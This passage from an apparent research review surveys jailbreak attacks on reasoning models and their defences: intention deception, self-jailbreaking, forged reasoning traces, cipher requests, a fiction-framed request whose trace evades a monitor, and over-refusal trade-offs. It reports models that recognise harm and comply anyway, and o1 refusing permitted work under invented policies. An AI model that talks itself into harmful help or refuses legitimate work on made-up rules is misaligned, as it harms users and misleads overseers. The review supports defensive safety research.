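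An early decision can also be correct, since a model does not need a long reasoning trace to refuse a blatantly harmful request. On one widely used set of direct harmful requests, gpt-oss-20b complied only 4.1% of the time, so nearly all its early decisions were correct and longer thinking could have improved its results only slightly.

The results on harder requests are more worrying. With thinking switched on, Qwen3-8B complied with 86.9% of the harmful requests in the main test. Its early decisions were mostly wrong, and its reasoning seldom corrected them. The premise that a model would refuse if it considered the request can therefore be false even when the model has thousands of tokens to consider it.

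Separating early decisions by whether they were correct would be more informative than averaging over all requests. An experiment could take requests that a model refuses when asked plainly, add a jailbreak, and read the model's early decision from the signal at the first thinking token. If the jailbreak shifted that signal towards compliance and the trace then shifted it back, deliberation would be protecting the model as the theory claims. If the decision stayed wrong through the trace, the next step would be to make the model spend the same number of tokens deciding whether to comply.

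## Attacks that succeed although the model deliberates

Some jailbreaks succeed even when the model considers the request. In some cases the model recognises the harm and helps anyway, which contradicts the assumption that it would refuse on reflection. In others the model would refuse if it understood the true request, but the attacker has misled it, so the jailbreak does not work by preventing or weakening reflection.

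### A consistent false purpose

In intention deception, an attacker keeps up an innocent-sounding purpose throughout a conversation so that a harmful aim looks legitimate. Wang, Sycara and Xie (2026), in *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception*, tested this on four commercial models. They used 100 general harmful requests and 100 about chemical, biological, nuclear and computer-security threats. These are the results for the general requests, with Qwen-Plus writing the attacker's messages:

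| Model | Harm in the direct answer | Harm only in an alternative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | 0% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 0% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25% | 34% | 59% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 51% | 63% |

An alternative is the help a model offers when it declines to answer a question directly. The results on the specialist requests were similar, with totals of 63% for GPT-5 and 53% for Claude. Two earlier multi-turn attacks never succeeded against Claude and succeeded on at most 3% of requests against GPT-5, so a long conversation alone does not explain the result.

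GPT-5's failures are especially informative because OpenAI trained it with safe completion. This method bases rewards on the model's reply instead of the user's apparent intent, and encourages the model to help as much as it safely can. In most of its failures, GPT-5 declined the direct question, so some safety check had evidently run. It then offered something else that seemed acceptable given the conversation's false purpose.

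The exact rates are somewhat uncertain. An attack counted as a success if a separate model judged that any reply in the session contained harmful material. That judgement is hardest for the alternatives, because the rules for information with both good and bad uses are often ambiguous. The rates also varied with the model that wrote the attacker's messages. When the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote them, the total rose to 79% for GPT-5 and fell to 36% for Claude.

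More thought can make deception work better, as with victims of long frauds who reason from the fraudster's evidence. Suppose a model estimates the odds that a user means harm and updates them with each message:

*new odds of harm = old odds × (chance that a harmful user sends this message ÷ chance that an honest user does)*

In an invented example, a model initially puts the chance of harm at 50% and treats each message as twice as likely to come from an honest user as from an attacker. Its estimate falls to 33% after one message and 3% after five. But an attacker who keeps to the cover story sends the same messages as an honest user, so they should hardly change the estimate. A model that carefully reads the whole conversation therefore underestimates the risk more than one that reads only the last message.

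Wang and colleagues did not compare different amounts of thinking, so whether this happens in practice remains untested. There is some evidence that directing a model to look for harm doesn't solve the problem. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model trained to assess whether a request is harmful before working on an answer. It refused more reliably overall but could still miss harmful intent behind a claimed educational purpose. It also sometimes refused harmless requests that contained words such as "kill".

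A false setting can also make the reasoning trace look harmless. *Chain of Risk* (2026) examines a case in which a model responded to a request presented as fiction with a fairly harmless trace, then gave usable harmful instructions in its answer. A monitor that read only the trace would have had little to flag.

### Recognising harm, then arguing for help

A model's own reasoning can also supply false reassurance that a harmful request is acceptable. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the term self-jailbreak for cases where a model recognises in its reasoning that a request is harmful but later overrides that judgement. They gave reasoning models 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection used to test resistance to jailbreaks, and divided each reasoning trace into the stages of noticing a risk, analysing it and choosing a response.

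Nearly 80% of Qwen3-32B's unsafe answers, and 93.7% of DeepSeek-R1's, followed a reasoning trace that identified the risk. These percentages cover only unsafe answers, so they don't measure how often the models failed or how often identifying a risk led to a refusal.

Mao and colleagues sorted the self-jailbreaks of five models into three patterns, and the proportions were much the same in each model.

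| Pattern | How the trace arrives at helping | Share of self-jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | It treats a disclaimer as enough to make the answer acceptable | 57–59% |
| Benign reframing | It reinterprets the user's purpose as innocent, for example as educational | 37–41% |
| Logical fallacies | It gets caught up in complicated or contradictory conditions in the prompt and draws a wrong conclusion | 2–5% |

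The warning pattern is the clearest counterexample to the suppression claim. The model still recognizes the harm, since it warns the user about it, but it has a poor rule for what to do next. Benign reframing resembles deception, except that the model itself produces the false picture. The logical fallacies might involve crowding out, because following tangled conditions takes extra work, but they are rare.

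This analysis relies on labels produced by other models. Two human experts agreed closely with the labels for self-jailbreaks, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.85. Most disagreements were about whether a case was a logical fallacy or a benign reframing, so the large share of warnings is probably reliable.

Mao and colleagues then trained models on corrected traces, a method they call Chain-of-Guardrail. One version keeps the part of the trace that notices the risk and rewrites the faulty analysis that follows. The other keeps the whole faulty trace and adds a self-check at the end. In Qwen3-32B, rewriting lowered the average attack success rate over five safety tests from 39.8% to 6.1%, and the self-check lowered it to 9.9%. The most effective attack in the comparison still succeeded 17.1% of the time after rewriting, down from 80.4%.

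Training on the rewritten traces barely affected the model's reasoning. Its average score on mathematics, science and coding tests fell from 85.8% to 84.9%, while a rival method with an attack success rate of 9.6% reduced it to 75.0%. But the model may have become more likely to refuse harmless requests, because the training requests were all harmful, and the main results do not include over-refusal rates.

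The self-check version worked well only when the model trained on the check and the final answer but not on the faulty reasoning before them. When Qwen3-8B trained on the whole text, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 22.4% of the time instead of 8.0%. A model trained on a bad argument followed by its correction apparently learns some of the bad argument.

### The same failure without an attacker

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that models' reasoning can justify helping with harmful requests even when nobody tries to manipulate them. They studied models trained to reason about mathematics, code or science, without further safety training. Before this training, the models complied with fewer than 5% of 313 plainly harmful requests, but afterwards they complied with 60% to 95%. These rates include mild cases, because the threshold for a harmful answer was 2 on a scale from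 1 (completely safe) to 5.

Self-jailbreaking accounted for about 20% to 60% of the harmful answers. This is lower than Mao and colleagues' share, partly because Yong and Bach used a stricter definition. They required the trace to contain a sentence giving a reason to help, such as an assumption that the user was a researcher, whereas Mao and colleagues counted any unsafe answer whose trace mentioned the risk.

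In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaks, the trace correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. The models also answered correctly 95% to 99% of the time when Yong and Bach asked them directly whether the requests were safe. They therefore had the information they needed to refuse, and no attacker had interfered with their thinking. This may also explain why some reasoning models in *SafeChain* were safer with their thinking removed, since they could no longer generate reasoning that led them to comply.

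Yong and Bach tested whether the arguments have any effect by pausing the model s1.1-7B at a self-jailbreaking sentence and having it write a different one. Across 102 cases, the original sentences raised an internal measure of compliance by 3.1 and lowered a measure of perceived harm by 2.9. The replacements changed compliance by −0.2 and perceived harm by 0.1. When they strengthened the perceived-harm signal straight after a self-jailbreaking sentence, the model refused more often.

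This is good evidence that the sentences change the model's internal state, but weaker evidence that they decide the answer, because the replacement experiment measured those signals and not the final responses. Ri and colleagues found that many changes of stance in reasoning traces leave the outcome almost unchanged, so some of these arguments may only accompany a decision the model has already made.

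Adding just 50 examples of safety reasoning to s1.1-7B's training data produced a model that refused more than 95% of harmful requests. About 37% of its safe responses still had self-jailbreaking in the trace, but the model had become less inclined to comply in general, and its arguments for helping no longer succeeded. The arguments for helping in a trace therefore matter less than how training has taught the model to respond to them.

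### Thoughts that the model did not write

An attacker can also insert fabricated reasoning written in the style of the model's own thinking. Ye and colleagues did this to frontier models and succeeded 60% of the time. To find out why it worked, they changed the inserted text in two ways. Replacing plausible reasons for helping with absurd ones that had no bearing on whether the request was harmful barely changed the success rate, which was 63% with the plausible reasons and 60% with the absurd ones. Keeping the arguments but removing the style of the model's thinking reduced it from 61% to 10%.

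The argument's apparent authorship therefore mattered far more than its quality, which had little effect. To measure how the model represents a passage's source, Ye and colleagues trained a readout on identical passages that differed only in their source labels, so the readout could learn nothing else. It gave the forged passages an average probability of 79% of being the model's own thinking, compared with 68% for the model's real thinking and 29% for forgeries without the style.

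The researchers also grouped all 626 attempts by the readout's score. Attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 90% in the highest. This trend partly repeats the comparison of styles, because the attempts included forgeries with and without the model's style.

### Suppression or deception?

An attack that forges the model's reasoning can leave the request undisguised. The forged reasons are absurd, and the model would presumably have rejected them if it had examined them. Deceiving the model about who wrote the reasoning therefore seems to suppress its deliberation.

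The better name for an attack that inserts text into the reasoning trace depends on how the text changes the trace. If it replaces the whole trace, the model answers without any written deliberation of its own, which is suppression. If it replaces only the opening, the model still deliberates but starts from a false conclusion, which is closer to deception. If it changes the subject of the trace, the model works on something other than the user's request, as in crowding out.

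*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the first two cases on models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the models answered 97% and 99% of 313 harmful requests safely. Inserting an unsafe opening into the trace lowered these rates to 79% and 81%, and replacing the whole trace lowered them to 70% and 73%.

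When the models could continue their own thinking, the smaller one therefore recovered only about 9 of the 27 percentage points it lost under full replacement, and the larger one about 7 of 26. The split is approximate because the two tests may not have used identical text. But it suggests that much of the loss comes from a false start that further thinking fails to correct. If missing deliberation were the only cause, the recovery should have been larger.

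### Spotting a bad thought and recovering from it

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested how well models recover on ordinary mathematics, science and coding problems. They inserted four kinds of text into the models' traces: empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question or a slightly altered one, and a mistaken solution. The models could then continue thinking.

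Large models were nearly perfect at identifying unrelated reasoning when asked whether it addressed the problem. When the same reasoning appeared in their own traces, they tended to continue it. In the worst case across all the tests, a model lost 92% of its original accuracy. The researchers read 30 failures by the largest model, with 70 billion parameters. In 29 of them, the model paused to check steps within the wrong line of thought, but didn't check whether it was answering the right question.

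Smaller models recovered better than larger ones from short inserted passages of unrelated reasoning. After such an insertion, the smallest model in the main family was 1.3 times as accurate as the largest, although the larger models normally did better on the problems. Adding an instruction to re-evaluate the reasoning changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 percentage points.

The same pattern appeared with jailbreaks. The researchers gave models a harmless problem and inserted one of 200 harmful requests into their thinking. In all three families they tested, the smallest models resisted the harmful request best and were the most likely to return to the harmless problem. When the harmful request came from the user instead, larger models in the main family were safer. A model's resistance to one kind of attack is therefore weak evidence of its resistance to the other.

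The usual explanation, that the jailbreak suppressed a safety check, does not fit this attack. The user's request was harmless, so a check would correctly have found nothing wrong with it. The harmful request arrived later, in the reasoning trace, which normally contains the model's own reasoning. To catch it, a safety check would have had to examine the trace as well as the prompt.

The advantage of small models also depends on the measure. Peng and colleagues inserted the first 200 words of a very unsafe model's reasoning into the traces of larger models from the same series. The share of safe responses fell from 72% to 35% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from 36% to 21% in the 7-billion-parameter one. The larger model's share fell further but remained higher. This test added unsafe reasoning to user requests, unlike the test that placed the harmful request itself in the trace.

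### Training models to recover

Peng and colleagues attribute the weakness to training that rewards good final answers but seldom makes a model recover from a bad start. *AdvChain* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which a small error grows over a trace because the model cannot correct it. Both papers propose training on flawed reasoning.

Peng and colleagues' method, RECAP, trains a model by inserting unsafe reasoning before it answers harmful requests and overly cautious reasoning before it answers harmless ones. The model earns a high reward only if it overrides the inserted text and gives a suitable answer. After this training, the 8-billion-parameter model answered 98.7% of harmful requests safely when its reasoning began with unsafe text, and 98.1% when the whole reasoning trace was replaced. When an attacker reset the reasoning and inserted the unsafe text three times, the rate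 was 97.4%, compared with 69.7% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

The model improved without refusing everything. On a test of harmless requests that sound alarming, its helpfulness score rose from 78.0% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 91.9% with RECAP. Safety on WildJailbreak, where nobody inserted any reasoning, rose from 72.9% to 88.8%.

Practice at overriding bad reasoning seems to matter most. When the researchers inserted safe reasoning during training, the model did worse than with no insertions, apparently because it could earn the reward by following the inserted text. Inserting unsafe reasoning before every harmful request also worked less well than doing so half the time, because the model never practised starting a safe trace itself.

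When the whole trace was replaced, the model could not write any reasoning of its own, yet it nearly always refused. This result is hard to reconcile with the suppression claim. Training had evidently taught the model to judge the request again as it began its answer, whatever the trace contained.

### Requests in an unfamiliar form

A safety check can also fail, however long it runs, because it doesn't detect that the request is harmful. Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalisation predicts this for encoded requests.

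As models improve, they can follow more codes. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that requests in an unfamiliar code worked on Gemini 3 and GPT-5 models but failed on GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5, which could not follow the code and produced only gibberish. Developers can train models to refuse requests in known codes, and *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (2024) found that well-known codes made less effective jailbreaks than new ones. The same paper found that models could infer a request's meaning after decoding only part of it.

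In the formula for the rescue test, inability means that *c*, the chance that the check catches a request when it runs, is very low. If *c* is 0.05 and the check already runs 90% of the time, forcing it to run every time lowers the attack's success rate only from 95.5% to 95%.

Few encoded requests are likely to be such pure cases. In Bin Safi's experiment, models often refused once they had decoded a request themselves. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks* offers the working hypothesis that the difficulty of communicating in code makes a model bypass its safety training while remaining helpful. That could be mismatched generalisation or crowding out. Testing the model with an equally difficult code that its safety training had covered would help distinguish the two.

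### Was the model considering the right question?

A defender of the suppression claim can reply that these models were thinking about the wrong thing. Under intention deception, a model may consider whether the user's story is consistent instead of what its answer would make possible. When a request is encoded, the model may think only about how to decode it. On this view, the attack still suppresses deliberation about whether to comply, even though the model thinks at length.

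The reply has some support. Fu and colleagues examined gpt-oss-20b's traces when it had to infer a harmful aim from scattered information in a long text:

| Thinking effort | Safe response | Did not recognise the harm | Warned but complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the model recognising harm that it had missed at low effort. It could evidently make the right judgement but often did not reach it. Fu and colleagues caution that reading the reasoning traces cannot establish that better recognition caused the safer responses.

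The reply is testable only if a defender names the right question before anyone sees the result. The defender might choose "Would this answer help someone cause serious harm, whatever the stated purpose?" and predict that asking it during an attack will restore refusal. This test needs the same controls as any other rescue test. If the model answers the question and still complies, the reply fails for that attack.

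The claim that jailbreaks work by stopping the model from asking the right question cannot be falsified if the right question is defined as whichever one would have led to a refusal. Every successful jailbreak would then show that the model failed to ask it. If further deliberation did not prevent the jailbreak, a defender of the claim could say that the model needed a better question or more time. Deception and self-jailbreaking would also count as suppression, so the term would no longer distinguish between causes.

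Measurements inside the model can help explain why an attack succeeded, because they do not depend on interpretations of the trace. Chua and colleagues found separate signals for harm and refusal in five model families. If an attack diverts a model from the question of harm, the harm signal should be weak during the attack and return when somebody asks the model about harm. If the model recognises the harm and complies anyway, the harm signal should stay strong while the refusal signal is weak.

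Yong and Bach's models fit neither pattern neatly. They recognised the harm in their traces, but the signal for it weakened as they argued for helping. There was no attacker, so this cannot be an example of a jailbreak preventing deliberation, although a defender could call it suppression by the model's own reasoning. The responses in which gpt-oss-20b warned the user and complied are also a problem for the defender's reply. They made up 10% of the total even at high effort, and in each the model had already reached the right question and answered it correctly.

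## Defences that make the model deliberate

If a jailbreak works by preventing a safety check, a developer can try to ensure that the check happens. The model can consider the request before answering, reconsider an answer it has already started, or leave the decision to a separate system.

### Teaching the model the rules

The best-known defence that acts before the answer is deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced for its o-series reasoning models. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes many safety failures to earlier training, which required chat models to respond at once and to infer the safety rules from labelled examples. The new method teaches a model the text of the safety policies and trains it to reason about them before answering.

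OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that it has trained to be helpful, without any safety data. Training then has two stages:

1. **Imitation.** OpenAI gives a reasoning model a request together with the policy for that kind of request, and records the reasoning trace and the answer. A second model, which can see the policy, scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones. It then deletes the policy from the remaining examples and trains the model to reproduce the trace and answer from the request alone. The model has to learn what the policy contains as well as how to apply it.
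2. **Reinforcement learning.** The model practises on requests, and a scoring model with access to the policy rewards the better answers.

People write the policies but do not have to write the example reasoning or answers. Constitutional AI also relies on written principles, but uses them only to produce training labels, so the model never learns to consult the principles.

OpenAI (2024) compared o1 with GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, in the o1 system card. GPT-4o responded safely to 71.3% of a set of difficult harmful requests, and o1 to 92.0%. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process, GPT-4o answered 92.4% and o1 94.0%. Both kinds of error were rarer with o1, but the two models differed in much more than their safety training, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from deliberating about policies.

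The tests also favoured the new method because they used jailbreaks that people had devised for models that did not reason about policies. The blogger thezvi pointed this out in *On Deliberative Alignment* and predicted new attacks aimed at the reasoning itself. Such attacks have since appeared, using forged reasoning or long harmless puzzles.

Deliberation can also lead a model to refuse for a bad reason. The OpenAI system card describes a user who asked o1 for a study plan to support a university application. The model reasoned that universities warn applicants against using AI to cheat, concluded that it must not write the text, and refused, although no policy prohibited it from helping. A monitor that checked about 102,000 of o1-preview's reasoning traces found 91 cases in which the model withheld information because of a policy it had invented.

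### Judging the answer instead of the user

OpenAI changed the method for GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why with two requests for the same hazardous technical details. OpenAI's o3 fully answered the neutrally worded request but refused the more suspicious-sounding one, because it had learned to judge the user's apparent intent, which an attacker can disguise.

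The replacement, safe completion, keeps both training stages. In the imitation stage, the model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement stage, two scoring models rate each answer from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product:

*reward = helpfulness × safety*

In an invented example, a detailed but dangerous answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and gets no reward. A bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and gets a reward of 0.1. A safe general answer scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and gets a reward of 0.6. The model gets the highest reward by giving as much help as the policy allows.

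Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in whether OpenAI had trained them with refusals or safe completions. They used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users and sampled four answers to each. Safe-completion training made answers safer when a request had both harmless and harmful uses, but made little difference to safety when the request was openly malicious. Among safe answers to malicious requests, those from the safe-completion version scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

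This comparison is much better controlled than the one between GPT-4o and o1. But both versions reasoned before answering, so it tests a change in what the model deliberates about, not the effect of deliberation itself. The model now considers what its answer would make possible, which should make it harder to fool with a cover story, but intention deception still worked on GPT-5 more than half the time.

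### Copies of the method in open models

Researchers outside OpenAI have copied deliberative alignment by training a chat model (the student) on reasoning traces written by a reasoning model (the teacher). *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) applied this method to six students of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The results depended on the choice of teacher, though not simply on its size. The largest student lost about half of its general ability when trained on traces from a teacher with 1.5 billion parameters.

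The student models learned to write safety reasoning but still gave unsafe answers, often after a trace that contained such reasoning. Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight answers to each harmful request. Many of the requests that had produced an unsafe answer on a single try produced safe answers more than half the time. In those cases the model was able to refuse but did not do so reliably, so an attacker who can keep trying has a better chance of getting an unsafe answer.

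A defender can also sample several answers to each question and keep the safest. Pathmanathan and Huang found that the internal states behind unsafe answers stayed closer to those of the original chat model, and used this to select the safest of eight answers. The selection cut attack success rates by an average of 28% to 35% on three tests, but it lowered scores by 7.6% in mathematics and 11.4% in general knowledge, and it requires generating eight answers to every question.

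### Reminders and written guidelines

A reminder can prompt a check with much less overhead, because it adds only a sentence or two to the prompt or the start of the reasoning trace. A one-sentence reminder helped busy people spot phishing emails, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in models in *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment*. They tested Qwen3-8B on harmful and harmless requests from WildJailbreak, with different texts added to the prompt.

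| Text added to the prompt | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 96.7% |
| Short safety reminder | 85.7% | 96.2% |
| OpenAI's usage policies | 83.6% | 95.7% |
| Guideline the model wrote itself | 95.7% | 96.2% |

The researchers produced the guideline by showing the model a few labelled examples and asking it to write rules that separated harmful requests from harmless ones. The model then tried the rules on further examples and revised them four times based on its mistakes. The researchers kept the version that the model scored highest.

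A second test used harmful requests disguised as teaching material. On its own, Qwen3-8B responded safely to only 6.7% of them. The short reminder raised this to 62.2% and the guideline to 93.3%, and the model still answered every harmless request. Reminding the model to check was therefore enough for many requests, but others also needed a rule that covered this kind of disguise.

The wording of the guideline mattered too. The smaller Qwen3-4B wrote one that told it to answer clearly fictional requests as usual, which left a loophole for role-play. When it used the 8-billion-parameter model's guideline, its average score on harmful and harmless requests rose from 77.6% to 92.8%. Wang and colleagues also trained the two larger models to behave as if they had the guideline without seeing it. These models kept a gain of 13 to 14 points in their average score on WildJailbreak.

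Other reminders come while the model is thinking. Progressive self-reflection (PSR) pauses at regular intervals to ask the model whether its text so far is harmful, and discards the latest passage if the answer is yes. SafeRemind measures the model's uncertainty about its next token. A sudden drop may mean that the model is settling on a response, so SafeRemind then inserts a question about whether the request could be harmful. Both methods need extra computation during the answer, and PSR needs another model call for every check.

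### Training a model to recover

Forced openings work because safety training mostly affects the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues therefore built training examples that consist of a harmful request, the first *k* tokens of a harmful answer, and a refusal. In half of the examples *k* is 0, which makes them ordinary refusals. In the rest, it is a random number from 1 to 100. The model learns to refuse from whatever point the harmful text stops.

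Training on these examples makes the model less likely to continue a harmful answer that has already begun. The researchers used only 256 of them and mixed them with harmless instructions and the model's own earlier answers so that it would remain helpful.

The training improved resistance to attacks that do not force an opening. The success rate of attacks using strings optimised by automated search fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on one set of requests and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another. For attacks that exploit unusual sampling settings, it fell from 54.9% to 11.3% and from 84.3% to 1.0%. The model's win rate in a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, but the main results do not report how often the model refused harmless requests that sound alarming.

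The retrained model could break off a harmful answer mid-sentence and refuse without writing a reasoning trace, so it evidently did not need extra thinking time. Retraining had made its judgement able to affect the answer even after the first few tokens. RECAP applies the same idea to reasoning traces by training reasoning models to override unsafe text in them.

### Deleting an answer under way

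A model that starts a harmful answer and then recovers still leaves the harmful fragment on the user's screen. Backtracking lets the model withdraw it. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to emit a special marker when an answer turned unsafe and then write a new one. The software deletes the answer before the marker from the user's view, but the text stays in the model's context, which may help it avoid the same mistake.

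After training only to imitate examples, Llama-3-8B used the marker on just 0.2% of harmful requests. Preference training, which taught it when backtracking was worthwhile, raised this to 49.9%. The resulting model gave unsafe answers 1.5% of the time, compared with 5.2% for a model trained on the same data without backtracking.

Those figures suggest that most of the deletions were unnecessary, because the comparison model rarely gave an unsafe answer. The researchers acknowledge these false alarms. On harmful requests, users waited about a second longer for the first word that wasn't deleted, and the system produced 12% less usable text per second. The models almost never backtracked on ordinary requests, so most users would notice no delay.

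Backtracking lowered the success rate of forced-opening attacks on Llama from 85.0% to 2.6%. It also worked fairly well against an attack that the researchers designed to suppress the marker; that attack succeeded 21.0% of the time. An attack that automatically rewrites known jailbreak prompts succeeded 37.0% of the time.

Llama backtracked in 84.5% of those answers. If the 37% success rate covers the same answers, at least 21.5% of the attempts succeeded after the model had stopped and started again, because only 15.5% of the answers had no backtracking. Starting again did not help in those cases, presumably because the prompt that had misled the model was still there.

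Starting again is also wasteful when a long answer contains one bad phrase. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) proposed going back only as far as the problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) simplified the method. Its models output the type of violation and the number of tokens to delete. Reinforcement learning rewards safe answers and successful corrections, and penalises deleting text that was already safe.

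On harmful requests from a collection of real chats, attacks succeeded 1% to 2% of the time against the trained models, compared with 24% to 28% against ordinary versions of the same models. When an attacker inserted harmful material into the middle of an answer, the success rate fell from 68–81% to 3–7%. General test scores hardly changed. Training each model took about 800 processor-hours on high-end chips.

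Both methods depend on software that can remove text before anyone uses it. Sel and colleagues suggest holding back a small part of the answer while the model writes. The methods are harder to apply to a model that calls tools, because deleting the text of a command does not reverse a payment the command has already made.

### Nine defences on four models

Most papers on defences test their own method, on test sets that they choose. Ri and colleagues ran nine of these defences on the same four reasoning models. Three add text while the model is thinking, namely PSR, SafeRemind and SafePath, which starts the trace with a short sentence about safety. The other six retrain the model:

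- STAR-1 uses 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety policies.
- SafeKey adds extra training on the sentence in each trace where the model turns towards a safe answer.
- R1-ACT inserts an explicit assessment of harm.
- ThinkSafe trains a model on safe traces that it wrote itself.
- STAIR and RAPO reward better safety reasoning, and RAPO also matches the amount of reasoning to the risk.

A standard measure called *d′* (d-prime) helps to show whether a defence made a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or only more inclined to refuse:

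*d′ = z(refusal rate on harmful requests) − z(refusal rate on harmless requests)*

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A model that refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often has a *d′* of 0. Under the usual assumptions, a model that only becomes more likely to refuse both kinds of request keeps the same *d′*. The values below follow from the error rates that Ri and colleagues published.

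| Defence | Qwen3-8B: attack success / over-refusal | *d′* | gpt-oss-20b: attack success / over-refusal | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% / 6.0% | 0.43 | 26.5% / 44.9% | 0.76 |
| PSR | 86.9% / 6.1% | 0.42 | 29.8% / 42.7% | 0.71 |
| SafeRemind | 80.8% / 11.0% | 0.36 | 21.3% / 49.2% | 0.82 |
| SafePath | 68.2% / 13.5% | 0.63 | 22.5% / 48.8% | 0.79 |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% / 45.5% | 0.34 | 71.7% / 14.8% | 0.47 |
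| SafeKey | 56.3% / 28.0% | 0.42 | 71.0% / 19.4% | 0.31 |
| R1-ACT | 57.0% / 37.8% | 0.13 | 54.6% / 46.7% | −0.03 |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% / 44.6% | 0.63 | 18.8% / 52.3% | 0.83 |
| RAPO | 34.7% / 35.0% | 0.78 | 44.0% / 67.5% | −0.30 |
| STAIR | 53.8% / 45.3% | 0.02 | 26.4% / 68.6% | 0.15 |

No defence lowered both the attack success rate and the refusal rate for harmless requests on either model. ThinkSafe cut Qwen3-8B's attack success rate from 86.9% to 30.9%, but the model then refused 44.6% of harmless requests, up from 6.0%. Ri and colleagues conclude that the defences mostly trade one kind of error for the other.

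The *d′* values mostly support that conclusion. RAPO, ThinkSafe and SafePath made Qwen3-8B more cautious and somewhat better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. But RAPO made gpt-oss-20b refuse harmless requests more often than harmful ones. All three reminders had the same effect on Phi-4-Reasoning, which then refused 70% to 72% of the harmless requests and 67% to 68% of the harmful ones.

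Retraining gpt-oss-20b on STAR-1, a small set of outside examples, raised the attack success rate from 26.5% to 71.7%. The retraining may have overwritten some of the extensive safety training OpenAI had already given the model, although nobody tested this. Ri and colleagues kept each defence's original settings for all four models, so tuning them for each model might have given better results.

The reminders also usually made the models reconsider less. Ri and colleagues again counted the changes of stance in each trace and the changes that affected the answer. These counts fell in 22 of 24 comparisons with the undefended models, by as much as 95% in Phi-4-Reasoning. SafeRemind on gpt-oss-20b was an exception, raising the number of changes that affected the answer from 0.09 to 0.13 per trace.

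With the reminders, Phi-4-Reasoning's over-refusal rate rose from 38.5% to at least 70.4%, which suggests that fewer changes of stance did not mean reaching the right decision sooner. The reminder seems to have steered the trace towards refusal, and the model then kept to that direction whether or not the request was harmful.

STAR-1 and SafeKey, which train on traces from other sources, changed the models differently. The activations at the first thinking token predicted the outcome less well, while the number of changes of stance that affected the answer stayed about the same. The models may therefore have made more of the decision during the trace. But both defences made gpt-oss-20b much less safe, so giving the trace more influence does not necessarily improve the answer.

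### Why the published results look better

The choice of test requests partly explains why these results differ from the defences' reputations. Ri and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B complied with 11.9% of the requests in AdvBench, a widely used set of direct harmful requests, but with 85.7% of those in WildJailbreak. The best-defended models refuse nearly everything in the easier sets, which leaves little room to measure improvement. The researchers therefore used harmful requests that look innocent and harmless requests that look dangerous, so a model that relied on appearances would do badly on both.

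Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, included AdvBench among their four main test sets for backtracking, and their undefended Llama model already gave few unsafe answers. Neither they nor Sel and colleagues reported how often their models refused harmless requests that sound dangerous, and their tests of knowledge, mathematics and general helpfulness would not reveal such refusals.

Harder tests are only part of the explanation. Fu and colleagues measured over-refusal on XSTest, which is easier than the sets that Ri and colleagues used. Without a defence, a 7-billion-parameter model based on DeepSeek-R1 refused 1.6% of the harmless requests. It refused 36.4% after training with STAR-1 and 41.2% after training with SafePath.

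Measured attack success also depends on how responses are scored. Wang and colleagues found that undefended Qwen3-8B gave unsafe responses to 51.4% of harmful WildJailbreak requests, while Ri and colleagues measured 85.7% compliance on the same collection. Wang and colleagues counted only responses that contained unsafe content, whereas Ri and colleagues counted any response that wasn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it was harmless. The two studies also used different samples, but the scoring rule probably accounts for much of the gap.

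The two studies also used different harmless requests. Wang and colleagues took theirs from the same two collections as the harmful ones, while Ri and colleagues chose collections that other researchers built to provoke mistaken refusals. The good results for a short reminder in the first study are compatible with the poor ones in the second, because a reminder can help a model with ordinary harmless requests and still make it refuse borderline ones.

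### Did the deliberation do the work?

A defence's success does not confirm the theory behind it. Training a model to reason about safety also gives it many more examples of refusing, and those examples might be enough. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) directly compares this training with training on plain refusals. In one example, the model trained on plain refusals turned down a harmful request without giving reasons, and the versions trained to reason about safety rules also refused. One request cannot settle whether the reasoning matters, but it shows why a control trained on plain refusals is necessary.

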